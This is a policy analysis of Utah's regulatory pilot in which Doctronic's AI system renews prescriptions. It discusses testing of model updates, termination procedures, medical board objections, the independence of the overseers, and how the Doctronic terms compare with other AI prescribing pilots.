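An update can reduce errors overall and still create new ones. Suppose the old version makes ten false approvals in 1,000 cases, and the new version avoids eight of those but adds three. The total falls to five, but the three new errors may involve a medicine group whose renewals physicians no longer approve in advance. For example, the old version might have escalated unexplained bruises every time, while the new one classes some of them as minor.

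The FDA addresses this problem with a predetermined change control plan. The maker of an AI device describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as passing, and what could go wrong. Once the agency authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review. Congress gave the agency this power in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

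Utah could put a similar plan in its contract with Doctronic. Retesting a new model would take three steps.

Doctronic would first run stored cases through the old and new versions, several times each because a language model's answers can vary between runs. Physicians would then read the cases in which the decision changed, without knowing which version made which decision. They would have few cases to read, since most decisions should stay the same. If the new version approved 1,000 stored cases with no new serious errors, the upper limit on the rate of such errors would be 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

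Stored cases can't test the interview, though, because a new version may ask questions that the old transcripts don't answer. So the second step would use actors or simulated patients with hidden problems, such as a woman on apixaban who mentions naproxen only if the system asks about painkillers by name.

Finally, physicians would go back to approving renewals in advance for a limited number of real cases. Doctronic should keep the old version ready in case the new one does badly.

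Smaller changes need less testing. Rewording the payment page needs no clinical test, and an update to the drug database mainly needs a check of the interaction warnings. It is hard to decide which changes are small, because changing a few words in a model's instructions can affect every decision it makes. Doctronic shouldn't make that judgment alone. If Doctronic uses another company's model, it also needs notice before the supplier changes or retires that model.

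### Who can stop the pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic can each end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Doctronic loses its protection from enforcement once notice of termination arrives.

A slower procedure applies if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations. The Office can ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the company can't produce an adequate plan, the agreement becomes void and the Division of Professional Licensing can pursue its usual penalties. A low agreement rate wouldn't clearly trigger this procedure, because the agreement sets no minimum rate. The state would probably have to use its general power to end the agreement or its power to require further safeguards instead.

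Ending the service overnight could hurt patients who are waiting for a renewal, such as someone with four days of apixaban left. The agreement has no plan for patients with open requests. In most cases, returning the decisions to physicians and keeping the service running would be safer.

That works only if the physicians are available. At the five minutes per approval assumed earlier, going from a 5% sample back to full review at 10,000 renewals a month would add about 790 hours of work a month. A company that had cut its reviewing staff after reaching phase three couldn't supply those hours on short notice. Utah should require Doctronic to have enough physicians on call, or limit the number of renewals whenever full review returns.

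### The medical board's call for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, "pending further discussion", in a letter dated April 20, 2026. The Associated Press dated the letter to March, the month when Zach Boyd, who directs the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, explained the pilot at a board meeting. The head of the board said that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from news reports in January.

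The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot, but its reply invited the board to examine the pilot's agreement and escalation figures, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists who could review them. In a footnote, officials suggested that board members had sidestepped the state's open meetings law by writing their letter outside a public meeting.

In April, the state had a reasonable argument against suspending the system, because a physician could still stop a bad renewal. That argument will no longer hold once phase two begins, so officials should give the board a new answer before they let any medicine group advance.

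The board has the better case on consultation. Doctronic's proposal, which the state signed in October 2025, promised to share benchmark results with the state medical board and presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. Someone could have told the members about it before January. The board isn't neutral, because its members are clinicians whose professions would lose some of their exclusive authority to prescribe. Their letter also didn't identify a patient the system had harmed. But they know more about prescribing than the people running the pilot.

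The board now has more influence but still has no veto. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the board has set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and receives new clinical proposals for comment. In June the American College of Physicians urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

### How independent the overseers are

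In July, the Associated Press reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the program. Utah has also assembled a larger advisory group. The state's partial list of members has twelve names, including five physicians, a pharmacist, a physician assistant, a state legislator and Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who has criticized the pilot. It also includes the chief executive of a health company and a partner at an investment firm. Their experience may be useful, but with about 40 new pilot proposals awaiting review, the state should publish every adviser's financial interests.

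Advisers mostly judge plans, so to find out how the system performs, the state has started an outside evaluation and recruited ten volunteer clinicians to check Doctronic's figures. The volunteers don't work for the company, but they would still depend on it if they saw only the cases and totals it chose to send. An independent evaluator should select the cases, have access to the full interviews, and be free to publish unfavorable results. Ten volunteers with other jobs may do a useful spot check, but they are a weak substitute for a paid team that has to report every quarter.

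Privacy rules can limit evaluators too. In the state's newer pilots, outside auditors review decision logs without patients' identities. They can spot a badly reasoned decision, but they can't check whether the patient later went to the hospital. For that, the state would need a trusted organization to link the logs to hospital records and then remove the names.

### Where the pilot stood in December 2026

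The agreement's twelve months ran out around October 24, 2026, and it is unclear whether the state extended them. Doctronic had to request any extension at least 30 days before the end. In an October 24 version of its answers, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still gave October 2026 as the end date and wrote that it had to decide on any continuation, but it didn't announce a decision there.

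Doctronic's terms of service still covered Utah renewals in late November, which suggests that the service was running. That doesn't prove the waiver was extended, because terms can stay online after a program ends. Doctronic might also have continued without the waiver if its physicians decided each request under ordinary telehealth rules. It would have needed the waiver for the AI system to issue renewals.

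The signed agreement allows the pilot one extension of up to 12 months, but the Utah Legislature raised the limit to two extensions in its 2026 amendments. If the parties changed the agreement to allow a second, the pilot could run until October 2028.

Phase one probably still applied to most or all of the medicines. In July physicians were reviewing every renewal, and in late October the Office explained how a medication group could advance but did not report that any had. The AI completed fewer than 600 requests from January through September, so if the state counts only those requests, no more than two groups could have reached 250 by then.

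The slow start used up much of Doctronic's twelve months, which began when the parties signed, about two months before the first renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the acne service Nolla Health starts the period only when the service opens to customers.

### Stricter terms for acne than for anticoagulants

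Utah has signed several more agreements since Doctronic's, including the one with Legion Health. In October, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported three additions: a pilot of first prescriptions for acne (Nolla), another refill program (August AI), and a pilot of care plans for pelvic floor therapy (Expect Fitness).

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
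|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews about 190 medicines | Renews psychiatric maintenance medicines | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and gels |
| Review before a prescription goes out | One physician, for the first 250 filled prescriptions in each group | One physician, for the first 250 requests | Two independent physicians, for every prescription in the first stage |
| Published pass mark | None | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% in the next 1,000 requests | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases |
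| Later review | Every decision for 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | Every decision for 1,000 requests, then a monthly random sample | Weekly review, then at least 10% a month |

Like Doctronic's pilot, August AI's begins with a physician reviewing each refill. It can move past this stage once it meets the benchmarks in its own agreement.

Legion's pass marks are strict, allowing at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000, but they rely on agreement, which is a flawed measure. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's system must also hand over patients who report suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

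Nolla's second condition is closer to a real safety test, although its 95% threshold looks more lenient. A hard stop is a fixed rule that blocks a prescription, for example because the patient is pregnant, under 18 or has severe acne. A system that approved everyone would fail with the first such patient. The weakness is again the small number of cases. If 300 patients used the service and one in ten had a hard stop, a perfect record would cover only 30 relevant cases. A system with that record could still miss nearly one in ten such patients in future. Planted cases would provide many more tests.

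The acne pilot also returns every decision to physicians immediately after a report of a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach. Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic response. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises patients in any active pilot a free consultation with a physician at any hour, but Doctronic's agreement doesn't include this either.

The state is more cautious about new treatments because starting one carries more clinical responsibility than continuing one. This is generally true because the AI has to make a diagnosis and the patient has no history with the drug. But the risk depends as much on the medicine as on whether it is new to the patient. A wrong apixaban renewal can cause a fatal bleed, while a wrong acne cream usually causes sore skin. The anticoagulants on Doctronic's list should therefore have at least two-physician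 review and automatic reversion.

Nolla's contract gives the Office less power to add safeguards than Doctronic's does. Doctronic must follow any further safeguards the Office prescribes, while Nolla must follow those "set forth in this Agreement". Changes to Nolla's safety plan also need every party's signature. If a new danger appears, the Office may have to negotiate with Nolla or threaten to end the agreement.

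### Other states

When Utah announced the Doctronic pilot in January, its Department of Commerce noted that Arizona and Texas had created AI sandboxes, programs in which a state can relax rules for a supervised test, and that Wyoming was preparing one. A sandbox makes a similar pilot possible but doesn't by itself permit an AI system to prescribe. State licensing laws generally let only licensed professionals prescribe, so a state that wants to keep AI systems from prescribing may not need a new law.

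Illinois's 2025 law on psychotherapy bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan the AI produces. The same rule for renewals would keep Doctronic's system in phase one permanently.
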